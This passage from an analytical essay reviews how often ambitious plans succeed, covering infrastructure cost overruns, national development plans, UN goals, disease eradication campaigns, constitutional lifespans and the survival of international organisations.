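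The best-known test of the method is in Britain, where the Treasury made it compulsory for large projects in 2003. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park 2021) compares results before and after. Fifty large public projects from the previous 20 years ran over budget by 38% on average, while 39 transport projects that the government approved later ran over by an average of 5%. British planners aimed for a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 62% of the projects did. American planners, who used computer simulations instead, aimed for 70%, but 53% of their 68 projects stayed within budget.

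These results are encouraging but are weaker evidence than they seem. Park counted contingency money as part of the budget, so an uplift reduces the measured overrun even if the project's cost doesn't change. Of the 39 later projects, 35 were roads, which run over budget less than most types of project. Park left out cancelled projects and those still under construction. Individual forecasts also remained poor, with results ranging from 58% under budget to 176% over.

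Between 2005 and 2007 the British government also changed how it managed road projects, adopting more realistic assumptions about inflation, requiring independent reviews of larger schemes, and bringing in contractors earlier. Chapman credits these changes for the improvement in English road budgets over much the same period. Neither study can separate the effect of better management from that of the new forecasting method.

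Most of the tests that Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed favored the method, especially when the past projects closely resembled the new one. A study of 420 public buildings in Turkey found that it made cost forecasts more accurate. But a case study of a large Danish project found no improvement, and the Icelandic roads agency had little to gain because its forecasts were already good. A study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank found that using the method to correct for optimism would have stopped some loss-making dams, but also some worthwhile ones, and would not have improved the economic results overall.

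It is also unclear whether the method works against deliberate deception. Flyvbjerg thought it had little potential where politics was the main cause of low estimates. Kahneman told Park that it should help there too, as long as independent agencies check the figures, because they can use past results instead of promoters' claims. But promoters who expect an uplift can submit a lower estimate. A sponsor promised a $1 billion railway may also refuse to budget $1.68 billion, the amount that would leave a 10% chance of an overrun, based on past rail projects.

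### Disputes over the data

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also challenged how Flyvbjerg measures overruns. Planners often enlarge or redesign a project between the decision to build and the signing of contracts. Measuring from the earlier date, they argued, treats the cost of these changes as if planners had underestimated the original project. Measuring from the contract gives smaller overruns. Flyvbjerg answers that the decision to build is the right starting point because it shows whether the people who approved the project knew what they were committing to. Contract prices are also biased, since contractors bid low to win work. He thinks planners should have expected changes of scope, and he regards their failure to do so as another result of optimism.

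Flyvbjerg's starting point is more useful for judging long-range plans, because someone deciding whether to back a plan needs to know how far the result may depart from the proposal, including any changes along the way. The other starting point is better for a contractor, who wants to know how costs will change after signing.

The critics also complained that Flyvbjerg's sample consists of whatever projects he could get data on, which is a real limitation. *Different Cost Performance* (2013) listed 161 large Dutch transport projects but had to drop 83 for lack of valid data. Flyvbjerg and colleagues concede that their sample may be biased, but they expect the bias to make projects look better than they are, because organizations that keep good records and share them are usually better managed. That is plausible, but projects that went wrong may also attract more auditors, which would bias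 the sample in the other direction.

Outsiders can't settle the matter because they don't have access to the database. Chapman objects to this and lists every road scheme in his own study so that others can repeat it. His results look much better than Flyvbjerg's, partly because he emphasizes the median overrun, which was 2.4%. The average was 10.4%, fairly close to the 15% that Flyvbjerg and colleagues report for roads worldwide. So for roads, at least, the open data roughly support the figures from the closed database. The worse headline figures come from including other types of project and from counting a project as a success only if it meets every target.

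### The hiding hand

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1967 that underestimating difficulties can be useful. He thought people also underestimate their own ingenuity, so planners who saw all the obstacles in advance would turn down projects they could have rescued. He called this the *Hiding Hand* because it hides difficulties from people for their own good. Hirschman had studied only 11 projects, and he told a colleague that he had deliberately emphasized unexpected successes.

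If Hirschman was right, unexpectedly high costs should usually come with unexpectedly high benefits. Flyvbjerg and Dirk Bester tested this on projects from 1927 to 2013, as Conversable Economist's *Infrastructure projects history of understated costs and overstated benefits* (2021) describes. In every category, costs were on average higher than forecast and benefits were lower. Categories with large cost overruns also tended to have large benefit shortfalls. Some individual projects fit Hirschman's pattern. However, the benefit figures mostly record how many people used a project in its first year, so they could miss gains that took longer to appear.

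The Sydney Opera House is the favorite example of those who side with Hirschman. It cost 15 times its original budget, and hardly any Australians now regret building it. Flyvbjerg replied that the controversy over the overrun wrecked the career of its architect, Jørn Utzon, and that the buildings he never got to design should count as a loss.

Hirschman's argument also works only if honest estimates would stop good projects. English roads are evidence against this, since 93% were worth more than they actually cost and would have passed an honest appraisal. But planners know roughly what a road will do. The argument is stronger for unfamiliar projects whose benefits nobody can estimate in advance, and records of costs and first-year use are weak evidence about such projects.

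## National plans and global goals with deadlines

A government that adopts a five-year plan writes down its targets and deadline in advance, as the sponsors of a railway do. The plan's results are harder to score because it may have hundreds of targets, the government that set them usually also reports on them, and most economies would have grown somewhat without a plan.

Nobody appears to have built a collection of national plans comparable to Flyvbjerg's database of projects. *The "New" National Development Planning and Global Development Goals* (Chimhowu, Hulme and Munro, 2019) found that the number of countries with a national development plan rose from 62 in 2006 to 134 in 2018, but it did not measure the plans' results. The nearest thing to an overall verdict is Albert Waterston's *Development Planning* (1965), a World Bank study of more than 100 countries. It concluded that governments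 had failed to carry out their plans far more often than they had succeeded, but gave no rate. The national plans discussed here are famous ones, so the ratio of successes to failures among them means little, as Shulman said of MIRI's list.

### Plans for whole economies

The Soviet Union's first five-year plan began in 1928. According to Alec Nove's *An Economic History of the USSR*, annual steel output rose from 4.0 to 5.9 million tonnes against a target of 10.4 million. Coal rose from 35 to 64 million tonnes against a target of 75 million, and oil came within 3% of its target. Stalin nevertheless announced in January 1933 that the country had completed the plan in four years and three months.

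The original plan left most farming in private hands for the time being. Stalin abandoned that policy in 1929 and forced most peasant households into collective farms within about three years. The famine that followed killed more than five million people. Economists still disagree about how much planning added to Soviet growth. Robert Allen's *Farm to Factory* (2003) gave planning much of the credit, while *Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?* (2013), by Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, concluded that Stalin was not necessary.

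India set a growth target for each of its twelve five-year plans between 1951 and 2017, and growth met the target in five of them. The third plan's target was 5.6% a year, but growth was less than 3% in a period that included two wars and a drought. After growth also missed the fourth plan's target of 5.7%, planners cut the next target to 4.4%, and growth then beat the target in four plans running. The largest margin came in 1992–97, but it is weak evidence that planning worked, because the government had just dismantled many of the controls it had used to direct industry.

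In 1958 China began what was probably the deadliest national plan in history. Mao Zedong's government set out to double steel output in a single year and overtake Britain within fifteen. It took farm workers off the land to run backyard furnaces and requisitioned grain based on inflated harvest reports, and tens of millions of people starved. Later plans were far less destructive, but officials took some targets very seriously. The plan for 2006–10 called for a 20% cut in energy used per unit of GDP, and the official result was 19.1%. Near the deadline, some local governments cut off electricity to factories and even homes to meet their targets.

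Made in China 2025, announced in 2015, covered ten industries and aimed to raise the domestic share of core components and materials to 70% by 2025. The *South China Morning Post* examined more than 260 of the plan's targets in 2024 and judged that China had met 86% of them. Planners hoped Chinese brands would sell 3 million electric and plug-in hybrid vehicles a year by 2025, and total sales in China reached nearly 13 million in 2024. Outside estimates put domestic production of computer chips far below the goal of meeting 70% of the country's demand. The program's own contribution to these results is less clear. *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?* (Branstetter and Li, 2022) found little sign that the program had made the listed companies it supported more productive or profitable, although the data covered only the early years.

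In 1991 Prime Minister Mahathir Mohamad set out Vision 2020, a thirty-year plan for Malaysia to become fully developed by 2020. It called for an economy eight times as large as in 1990, which required growth of about 7% a year. The economy grew faster than that until the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98 and ended the period between four and five times its original size. In 2019 the government replaced the plan with one for 2030. Malaysians had become much richer, so the plan failed mainly in missing its target for the size of the economy.

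Saudi Arabia launched Vision 2030 in 2016 to reduce its dependence on oil. Women's workforce participation passed the 30% target years early, and the government raised the target to 40%. Foreign investment remains far below the goal of $100 billion a year. In its report for 2024, the government stated that 93% of the plan's indicators had met or nearly met their interim targets.

The plan's best-known project is NEOM, a new region on the Red Sea with an announced cost of $500 billion. Its planners designed a city called The Line as two mirrored walls 170 km long that would house more than a million people by 2030 and eventually nine million. By 2024 they reportedly expected to finish only 2.4 km by 2030. Saudi Arabia's state investment fund suspended work on The Line in 2025, and press reports in early 2026 described plans for something far smaller, possibly with data centers on part of the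 site. In January 2026 organizers postponed the 2029 Asian Winter Games, which NEOM's mountain resort was supposed to host. The government can report 93% despite these setbacks because a tally of indicators weights them all equally.

### Apollo and the Fifth Generation

In May 1961 President Kennedy proposed landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade. Apollo 11 did this in July 1969, which makes it one of the clearest cases of a government reaching an ambitious goal on time. The goal was easy to verify, a single agency ran the program, and rivalry with the Soviet Union kept Congress funding it. At its peak NASA received more than 4% of the federal budget. Its administrator, James Webb, reportedly almost doubled his engineers' cost estimate before giving it to Congress. The achievement did not last, though. NASA cancelled the final three landings, and astronauts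 last walked on the Moon in 1972.

Japan's trade ministry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build, within ten years, computers that could reason with large stores of knowledge, understand speech and translate languages. The ministry spent about $400 million, and its researchers built working parallel computers, but the machines could not do most of what the ministry had advertised. Few companies wanted them, because ordinary computers had become faster and cheaper. In 1992 the ministry offered the software to anyone for free.

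Both programs had a deadline of about ten years and steady government support. But Kennedy's goal did not depend on what happened in the rest of the economy, while the Japanese planners had to guess which approach to computing would still be useful in 1992. NASA also spent about sixty times as much, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the choice of goal from the effect of the money.

### The direction of the one-child policy's effect

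A government campaign may have caused part of the fall in Chinese fertility before the one-child policy. From the early 1970s, officials pressed couples, often coercively, to marry later, wait longer between births and have fewer children. The one-child policy replaced this campaign around 1980. At the same time, a new marriage law allowed people to marry younger than many local officials had been permitting. Marriages surged, and fertility stopped falling for much of the 1980s. Compared with continuing the earlier campaign, the change of policy may have raised the number of births for several years.

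Estimates of the long-run effect also depend on what is assumed would have happened without the restrictions. The Chinese government has credited its birth restrictions with preventing 400 million births. Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015), in *Challenging Myths about China's One-Child Policy*, rejected that number and gave most of the credit to economic development and the earlier campaign. Goodkind (2017), in *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions*, compared China with other countries and defended estimates of about that size, but for all restrictions since 1970. It also isn't settled whether preventing births was a benefit, since China's population is now shrinking and the government pays parents to have children.

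### What became of the UN's goals

Global goals are easier to count than national plans because UN bodies have kept lists of them. *The MDGs in Historical Perspective* (Jolly 2010) counts about 50. Richard Jolly, a development economist and former senior UNICEF official, wrote the paper to answer cynics who thought that governments hardly ever reached such goals and that the eradication of smallpox was the exception.

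*Global Goals* (Jolly 2003) sorts the goals into four grades. A goal was "largely achieved" if developing countries reached it as a group and a large majority reached it individually. It was "considerably achieved" if they reached or nearly reached it as a group and about half to two thirds reached it individually. The journal version, *Global Development Goals* (Jolly 2004), lists eight goals as largely achieved, eight as considerably achieved, three as partly achieved and six as failures. By that count, 16 of 25 goals (64%) were at least considerably achieved.

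Jolly's grading is generous. The goals graded "largely achieved" include eradicating polio and Guinea worm, a parasite that people catch from drinking water. Both were due to be eradicated by 2000, and neither has been yet. Another is the "earliest possible" ratification of a convention on children's rights, a goal that had no fixed deadline. A goal of cutting malnutrition by a third counts as considerably achieved, although the reduction was 17%. Jolly acknowledged using some judgment to reward large improvements. He also wrote that no goal had been reached by its target date in all developing countries, so the success rate is zero by the strictest standard.

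Whether a goal was met sometimes depended more on the target than on performance. Economic growth in developing countries averaged 5.5% a year in the 1960s, above the UN's target of 5%, and 5.6% in the 1970s, below its target of 6%. The UN raised the target again for the 1980s, to 7%, and growth fell to 4%.

Jolly's best argument compares two health campaigns of the 1980s. The UN wanted everyone to have safe water and sanitation by 1990. Almost no country met that target, and people still describe the campaign as a failure, although access to safe water more than doubled. UNICEF wanted 80% of young children in developing countries to be immunized against six diseases by 1990, and it reported success, with coverage up three- or fourfold. Both campaigns made large gains, but only the one with a reachable target got credit for them. Neither campaign's results show how much would have happened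 without a global goal. For the UN's 1960s growth target, Jolly knew of no record that the UN had done much more than advocate and monitor.

Governments adopted the Millennium Development Goals after a summit in 2000, and the goals ran until 2015. Fourteen of the 18 targets can be assessed with numbers, according to Our World in Data's *Millennium Development Goals*. The results were mixed. The world met the target of halving extreme poverty, and the number of extremely poor people fell from 1.75 billion in 1999 to 836 million in 2015, according to UN Tribune's *Were the MDGs Successful?* (2015). But much of the decline was in China, where rapid growth had begun long before the goals existed. Deaths among young children fell by about half, short of the promised two thirds.

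The Sustainable Development Goals followed, with 169 targets, most of them due in 2030. The United Nations' *Progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals* (2026) assesses the 139 for which there are trend data:

| Status in 2026 | Share of 139 targets |
|---|---|
| On track | 15% |
| Moderate progress | 21% |
| Marginal progress | 32% |
| No progress | 17% |
| Worse than in 2015 | 15% |

A separate projection by a UN-backed research network is almost the same, with 16% of targets likely to be met, according to the Daily Tribune's *Despite geopolitical headwinds and slow progress global commitment to SDGs holds strong* (2026). Another pandemic or a sudden improvement could still change these forecasts. Some targets are already out of reach in practice. To meet the maternal mortality target, countries would have had to cut the death rate by 14.8% every year from 2024 to 2030, far faster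 than they ever have. Malaria was supposed to end by 2030, but its incidence has risen since 2015. The global averages don't show the many national successes, such as the 134 countries that had met the child mortality target by 2024.

The Aichi biodiversity targets, 20 goals that governments agreed on in 2010 for the following decade, have the worst record. Governments fully achieved none of them, according to a summary in *Nature* (2020) of the Convention on Biological Diversity's final assessment. They partially achieved six, meaning that they met at least one part of each. The 20 targets had 60 parts in total, and governments achieved seven (12%) and made some progress on another 38.

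Yet conservation work prevented between 11 and 25 bird and mammal extinctions during the decade, by the same assessment, even though the plan failed on every target. Some of the people working toward those targets would have done the work anyway. Governments have since agreed on 23 new targets for 2030. In October 2026 the Convention on Biological Diversity acknowledged in *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) that the world was off track to meet them.

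### Campaigns to eradicate diseases

Eradication means permanently reducing a disease to zero cases worldwide, so there is little room to argue about whether a campaign succeeded. Public health organizations have run seven major eradication campaigns against human diseases since 1909.

| Disease | Campaign or first deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hookworm | Began 1909 | Still widespread |
| Yellow fever | Began 1915 | Abandoned; the virus also lives in monkeys |
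| Yaws | 1952–64 | Cases fell 95%, then rose again |
| Malaria | 1955–69 | Abandoned |
| Smallpox | Within ten years of January 1967 | Last natural case in October 1977 |
| Guinea worm | By 1991 | Ten human cases in 2025 |
| Polio | By 2000 | 48 cases by late October 2026 |

One of the seven campaigns succeeded, a rate of 14%. With the uniform prior described earlier, the estimate is 2/9, or 22%, and the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 53%. Two of the other six campaigns are still going, and if both succeed, the count will rise to three out of seven. Including animal diseases adds another success, rinderpest, a cattle disease that the world eradicated in 2011.

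Even smallpox eradication missed its deadline, by about ten months. *Yaws Eradication*, a 2012 article, observed that practically every such campaign had fallen behind its original date, and considered a new target of eradicating yaws by 2020 highly improbable. *Eradication of Yaws* (Asiedu, Fitzpatrick and Jannin, 2014) argued that the target was achievable with modest support, since a single oral dose of an antibiotic now worked as well as an injection. Its authors included World Health Organization (WHO) staff leading the effort. Countries missed the target, and the WHO moved it to 2030. In this one case, the outside view, based on the record of earlier campaigns, was more accurate than a detailed argument by experts.

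Smallpox was an unusually good candidate for eradication. *Use of 'eradication' in HIV cure-related research* lists the reasons: one vaccination gave lifelong immunity, the virus had no animal host, and its symptoms were easy to recognize. According to *Towards the endgame and beyond*, smallpox and rinderpest both had vaccines that did not need refrigeration. The base rate for all seven diseases therefore understates the chance of eradicating a disease that resembles smallpox and overstates it for other diseases, but a single success is too little data to estimate the size of either error.

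The campaign against yaws, a disfiguring skin and bone infection, shows how a nearly complete effort can fail. Between 1952 and 1964, teams in 46 countries screened about 300 million people and treated over 50 million. When only 5% of cases remained, governments handed the work to ordinary local health services, which were too weak to find the remaining cases. Money and attention moved elsewhere, and by the late 1970s yaws was spreading again in Africa, Asia and the Pacific.

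Guinea worm has come even closer to eradication. An estimated 3.5 million people caught it in 1986, according to The Carter Center's *10 Guinea Worm Cases Reported Last Year, Lowest on Record*. Researchers later discovered that dogs were also spreading the worm, which forced planners to abandon the 2020 deadline. That was their fourth deadline, after 1991, 2009 and 2015, and the current one is 2030, according to Our World in Data's *Eradication of Diseases* (2014). Cameroon alone reported 445 infected animals in 2025, according to The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low*.

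The remaining obstacles to eradicating polio are mostly political. Nigeria had a surge of cases in the early 2000s after rumors about the vaccine led to an eleven-month boycott. In 2003 Jolly reported that eradication was expected by 2006, but wild polio still circulates continuously in two countries, Afghanistan and Pakistan. Afghanistan had 42 cases by October 2026, twice its total for all of 2025, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). Afghan officials blamed the mass return of refugees from Pakistan. Pakistan hopes to be free of polio by 2029–30, which requires stopping transmission by early 2027, according to Abbasi's *Pakistan eyes polio-free status by 2029-30* (2026).

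These campaigns have succeeded in some respects. The Carter Center estimates that the one against Guinea worm has prevented more than 100 million cases. But health workers must keep searching until the last infection is gone, because a few missed cases can undo the result. A few exceptions can likewise undo any plan that needs every participant to comply.

### How planners improve their own scores

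Officials can raise a success rate by choosing what to measure. Soviet planners often set targets for steel sheet by weight, so factories made it thicker than customers wanted. Under the Aichi targets, governments met the goal for how much land and sea to protect but missed the parts about the quality of protection, which is harder to measure and deliver. Measures tend to become misleading once people are rewarded for meeting them, a pattern known as Goodhart's law.

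They can also change the target. In 1996 governments promised to halve the number of hungry people in the world by 2015. The Millennium goal was instead to halve the proportion of people who were hungry, measured from 1990. If the population grows by 40% while the hungry share halves, the number of hungry people falls by only 30%. The 1990 baseline also let countries count ten years of progress made before the goals existed. Kapila called the choice of 1990 "artful" in *Understanding the rise and fall of global development goals is vital*. Similarly, UNICEF's 80% immunization target became 75% for Africa in the late 1980s, shortly before the deadline.

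Some revisions are legitimate. UNICEF had good reason to choose a target of 80% vaccination coverage over the 100% that the WHO originally wanted, since unvaccinated children also benefit when most others are immune. The discovery of Guinea worm in dogs changed what eradication required.

Self-reporting adds another bias. On average, countries reported that they were on track to meet 34% of their own biodiversity targets and to exceed another 3%, according to Down To Earth (2020), but collectively they met none of the Aichi targets in the same period. Many national targets were weaker than the global ones, so the countries weren't necessarily lying. The same gap has appeared under the new framework, according to Xinhua's *World Insights* (2026). Some governments do falsify results, however. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martínez, 2022) compares official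 figures with the brightness of countries at night and estimates that autocracies exaggerate their growth by about a third.

Independent checks can overturn a reported success long after people have celebrated it. In 1990 the best available data put average immunization coverage in developing countries at 80–82%, just above the target. Household surveys later lowered the estimates to 73% for the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, and 74% for measles. To its credit, UNICEF paid for many of these surveys.

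Headline figures can also mislead when what they count changes. In 2024 the UN announced that 17% of the Sustainable Development targets were on track, according to ThePrint's *Only 17% of SDG targets on track* (2024). The key messages of the United Nations' *The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* (2026) give 36% as "on track or making moderate progress", which News On AIR's *Only 36% of global SDG targets on track, says UN report* (2026) shortened to "on track". The share actually on track had fallen to 15%, although anyone comparing the two headlines would think it had doubled.

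### When state schemes become disasters

Missing a target is usually harmless compared with the famines in the Soviet Union in 1932 and China in 1959. The political scientist James Scott tried to explain such disasters in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). He argued that governments need to simplify a society before they can tax or manage it, which he called making it *legible*. Surnames, land registers and straight streets help officials see what is there. In Scott's account, plans go wrong when planners mistake this simplified picture for the society itself.

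Scott's model case is German forestry in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Foresters who cared mainly about timber replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, usually Norway spruce. The first generation grew very well, but later ones did worse because clearing away the undergrowth, dead wood and other species had damaged the soil and left the trees vulnerable to pests and storms. The foresters' accounts had not included the value of what they cleared.

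He thought four conditions together produced the worst human disasters:

1. The state has simplified nature and society so that it can administer them.
2. Its leaders have an overconfident faith in scientific design, which Scott called *high modernism*.
3. It is authoritarian enough to force its design on people.
4. Civil society is too weak to resist.

Soviet collectivization had all four. Scott also examined Tanzania in the 1970s, where the government moved at least five million people into planned villages. Officials chose many sites for their access to roads, and farmers could no longer use what they knew about their old land. Scott called such practical local knowledge *metis*. Food production fell, though drought contributed.

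Scott chose schemes that had failed, so his book can't show how often schemes with the same features succeed. Smallpox eradication is a partial counterexample to his argument. It was a standardized global program run by experts, and vaccinators in South Asia sometimes used force. But when mass vaccination proved too slow in some places, its managers switched to finding each outbreak and vaccinating the people around it, which depended on local people reporting cases. Scott could reasonably say that the schemes he studied lacked this flexibility.

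South Korea is a stronger counterexample for defenders of industrial policy, the practice of steering investment toward chosen industries. In 1973 Park Chung Hee's military-backed government began building up steel, shipbuilding, chemicals and other heavy industries. The country reached its goal of $10 billion in annual exports in 1977, about three years early. In *Manufacturing Revolutions*, Nathan Lane found that the chosen industries grew faster than others, that companies buying from them also gained, and that the benefits outlasted the program. Park's government fit much of Scott's description, since it was authoritarian, ambitious and hard on its opponents.

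Alice Amsden's *Asia's Next Giant* (1989) attributes the difference to discipline. Korean companies got cheap loans only if they performed, usually judged by their exports. Foreign customers had no reason to please the government, so officials could see within a few years which companies were failing and withdraw support. Stalin's planners had no comparable check, and Mao's relied on harvest reports from officials who were afraid to send bad news.

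Korea, like Tanzania, is a selected case. Many governments in Latin America, Africa and South Asia also protected favored industries, often without enforcing performance standards, and many of those industries never became competitive. Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2023), in *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, reviewed newer studies and found them more favorable to industrial policy than economists' traditional view. But the studies mostly estimate the effects of particular policies, so they don't provide the missing count of how many national plans reached their goals.

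## Constitutions and international organisations

Constitutions and most international organisations have no deadline. Their founders mean them to last, so the natural measures of success are how long they survive and whether they still do their job. Researchers have used recorded start and end dates to estimate lifespans for hundreds of cases.

These records include only institutions that were established. Chilean voters rejected draft constitutions in 2022 and 2023, but statistics on constitutional lifespans count neither as a failure. Abandoned projects are likewise mostly missing from Flyvbjerg's database.

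### How long constitutions last

*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) tried to list every constitution that an independent state had adopted since 1789. A document qualified if it called itself a constitution or basic law, if it claimed to be the highest law, or if it set up or suspended a legislature or executive. A constitution ended when a government suspended it or replaced it without following its amendment procedure. States had adopted 792 constitutions by 2006, of which 518 had been replaced, 82 had been suspended and 192 were still in force.

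Their survival model treats those 192 as censored and estimates that half of all constitutions end within 18 years and that 19% reach the age of 50. The later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), gives 19 years instead of 18.

Other numbers from the same research project are also in circulation:

| Figure | Published | Statistic | How constitutions still in force count |
|---|---|---|---|
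| 8 years | 2006 | Median | At their age so far |
| 14.9 years | 2006 | Mean | At their age so far |
| 16 years | 2007 | Mean | Unclear, probably the same |
| 17 years | 2007 | Mean | Unclear, probably the same |
| 18 years | 2007 | Median | As censored |
| 19 years | 2009 | Median | As censored |

The two lowest figures come from a 2006 draft by Elkins and colleagues, and the 16-year figure comes from the University of Illinois's *Well Constituted Constitutions* (2007). The draft must have included constitutions still in force at their current ages, because its North American average of 39.4 years is hard to explain without the US Constitution, then 217 years old. This method counts a constitution adopted in 2004 as having lasted about two years, even if it goes on to last a century. Half of all constitutions date from after 1961, so many were still young, and the median of 8 years is therefore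 much too low.

A few very old documents raise the means above 8, but the means are probably too low as well. If the hazard rate were constant and the half-life 19 years, the mean lifespan would be 19/0.693, or about 27 years, so 19 makes more sense as a median than as a mean, though the researchers have described it both ways.

The publisher's description of Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton's *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) gives another figure, that only half of constitutions last more than nine years. This is probably a misprint, since the University of Illinois' otherwise identical description has "nineteen".

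### Testing the half-life

With a half-life of 19 years, the formula given earlier implies that 69% of constitutions survive for 10 years, 48% for 20 and 16% for 50. For a century, it gives

S(100) = 2^(−100/19) ≈ 2.6%

Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, counted 14 constitutions that had lasted 100 years, out of more than 900. Only those dating from 1914 or earlier could have reached that age by then, and about three quarters of the total date from after 1923. If roughly 225 were old enough, about 6% of them lasted 100 years, more than twice the share the formula predicts. The share of all the constitutions is about 1.5%, which is below the prediction, but it includes those too recent to have reached 100.

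A fairer test uses only constitutions that had time to reach 100 years. States adopted 37 constitutions between 1789 and 1814, and three of them (the American, Norwegian and Swedish ones) lasted a century, while the formula predicts one. Two of the three were still in force in 2014, although a constant half-life would have made even one survivor very unlikely by then. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that constitutions are less likely to end once they are old.

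The book's own estimates support this. A constitution's risk of ending peaks at 2.7% a year around age 15 and falls to 2% by age 50, according to a passage quoted in I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009). These rates don't quite fit the book's other results, since even a constant 2.7% would give a half-life of 26 years. Still, a 19-year half-life seems a reasonable approximation for the first 50 years and too pessimistic after that.

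Lifespans also vary widely between countries. Constitutions have lasted 32 years on average in western Europe, 12.4 in Latin America and 10.2 in Africa. The expected lifespan of a new constitution in a stable, rich country is longer than the overall average of 19 years. The cases are not all independent, since the Dominican Republic and Haiti, which share an island, account for 53 of the 792 constitutions.

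### Does design make constitutions last?

In Elkins and colleagues' theory, a leader who wants more power than the constitution allows can accept the limit, amend the constitution or get rid of it. Presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia won amendments that let them run for re-election. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela faced hostile legislatures and instead oversaw new constitutions, in 1993 and 1999, that extended the presidential term. If amendment gives ambitious leaders a legal way to get what they want, constitutions that are easy to amend should last longer.

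The 2007 results fit this theory. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that was a standard deviation harder than average. The yearly risk of a constitution ending was 43% lower where courts could review whether laws complied with it. Coups more than doubled the risk. Constitutions ratified by the public or by an elected convention lasted longer in democracies but not in dictatorships. Longer constitutions survived slightly better, although Elkins and colleagues had expected detailed ones to be more fragile because they constrain leaders in more ways.

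Norway's constitution has the three features that Ginsburg and Melton recommend: inclusion, detail and flexibility. The assembly that wrote it in 1814 had 112 members, 37 of them peasants. Only three of the 37 constitutions written up to that time were longer. One parliament proposes an amendment, and a parliament elected later approves it by a two-thirds majority. Norwegians have passed 316 amendments in 67 different years. They turned a constitutional monarchy into a parliamentary democracy and extended the vote from property owners and officials to all adults without replacing the document.

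But Ginsburg and Melton chose Norway because its constitution survived, and the Norwegian foreign ministry funded their paper. They acknowledge that good design would not have been enough. In 1940 King Haakon refused the German invaders' demand that he recognize Vidkun Quisling's puppet government. Had he agreed, Norwegians might have wanted a new constitution after the war. The US Constitution does poorly on all three features and has lasted even longer. Ginsburg and Melton compare it to Jeanne Calment, who smoked until she was 117 and lived to 122.

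The statistical evidence is also less settled than the 2007 results suggest. In the 2006 draft, constitutional review by courts was associated with shorter constitutional lifespans, and neither public involvement nor detail had a clear effect. Only ease of amendment was associated with longer lifespans in both versions. The draft measured ease of amendment by how often countries amended their constitutions, which could reflect political stability. The 2007 paper improved on this by estimating how easy the formal rules made amendment.

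A constitution's design may also result from conditions that themselves help it last. Ginsburg and Melton point out that negotiators who trust each other can agree on more details. That trust might protect the constitution even if the text were short. *An Examination of the Long-Term Determinants of Constitutional Endurance* (Kyriacou and López Velásquez, 2015) added geography, diversity and historical legacies to the model, because little was known about how such long-term factors affect survival. No one can assign amendment rules to countries at random, so some doubt about causation will remain.

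Part of the link between amendment and endurance arises because an amended constitution counts as surviving, however large the changes. South Korea has overhauled its system of government several times through formal amendments, while other countries have made small changes and called the result a new constitution. These cases are exceptions, and most replacements changed the constitution substantially. When Elkins and colleagues compared texts on 92 features, new constitutions had a correlation of 0.53 with the ones they replaced, compared with 0.98 for texts before and after a year of amendments.

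A bigger problem is that easy amendment can preserve the document while removing the limits it was supposed to impose. If a president removes a term limit by amendment, the constitution still counts as having survived. Mexico's 1917 constitution has lasted more than a century, but for decades the country's politics did not match it, and real electoral competition came only in the 1990s. Data on whole constitutions can't show how long a particular rule lasted or whether leaders obeyed it.

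### Institutions imposed from outside

Foreign powers have sometimes tried to give a country lasting institutions by force. Elkins and colleagues identified 89 foreign occupations, 42 of which were associated with a new constitution. They expected these constitutions to be fragile, because the power that enforces them eventually leaves. In their model, the lifespans of these constitutions did not differ significantly from those of others, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large difference.

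Individual constitutions vary widely in how long they last. Japan's constitution of 1946, which American occupation officials largely drafted, is still in force. Afghanistan's constitution of 2004, written with heavy foreign involvement, lasted until the Taliban retook Kabul in 2021, as American troops were leaving.

In *Forced to Be Free?* (2013), Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten examined whether imposed governments became democratic, which is closer to asking whether the institutions worked. They studied 70 twentieth-century cases in which a foreign power overthrew a government. Replacing the leader did little for democracy. Organizing elections and building democratic institutions helped much only if the country was already fairly rich, socially homogeneous and experienced in representative government. West Germany and Japan met these conditions much better than Afghanistan or Iraq.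 The most frequently cited successes therefore come from countries that had good chances of becoming democratic anyway, and they are a poor guide to what outsiders can achieve elsewhere.

### Dead and "zombie" organisations

By the usual definition, an intergovernmental organisation has at least three member states, a permanent secretariat or headquarters, and regular meetings. Governments founded 561 such organisations between 1815 and 2005, and 218 of them (39%) had ceased to exist by 2015.

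The organisations that ended had lasted 23 years on average, which excludes the 343 organisations that survived. Of the 24 founded before 1900, 11 were still operating in 2015. If they had been as short-lived as constitutions, fewer than 2% would have survived that long.

The end of an organisation did not always mean that cooperation had failed. Successors replaced 61 of the organisations that ended, as the United Nations replaced the League of Nations, and another 40 merged with or joined other bodies. Only about a fifth of all 561 ended without another organisation taking over.

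The risk of an international organisation ending has varied widely over time. About 29% of existing organisations ended in the 1940s, but only 5% in the 1980s. If those rates had continued, the half-lives would have been about 20 years and 135 years. The share rose to 18% in the 1990s, after the Cold War. *What Kills International Organizations?* identifies outside shocks as a leading cause of organisations ending. A single half-life would therefore mislead anyone planning for a particular decade, because many organisations tend to end together when relations between major powers change.

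Organisations with global membership have lasted much better than regional ones, and technical and scientific bodies better than economic ones. Security organisations have been the most likely to end without a successor. Large and important organisations seldom close, and *The Death of Major International Organizations* found only 21 cases since 1815. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* found that the risk of death grows with the share of members that leave, but that organisations tend to survive the exit of a region's dominant power, which often returns after reforms.

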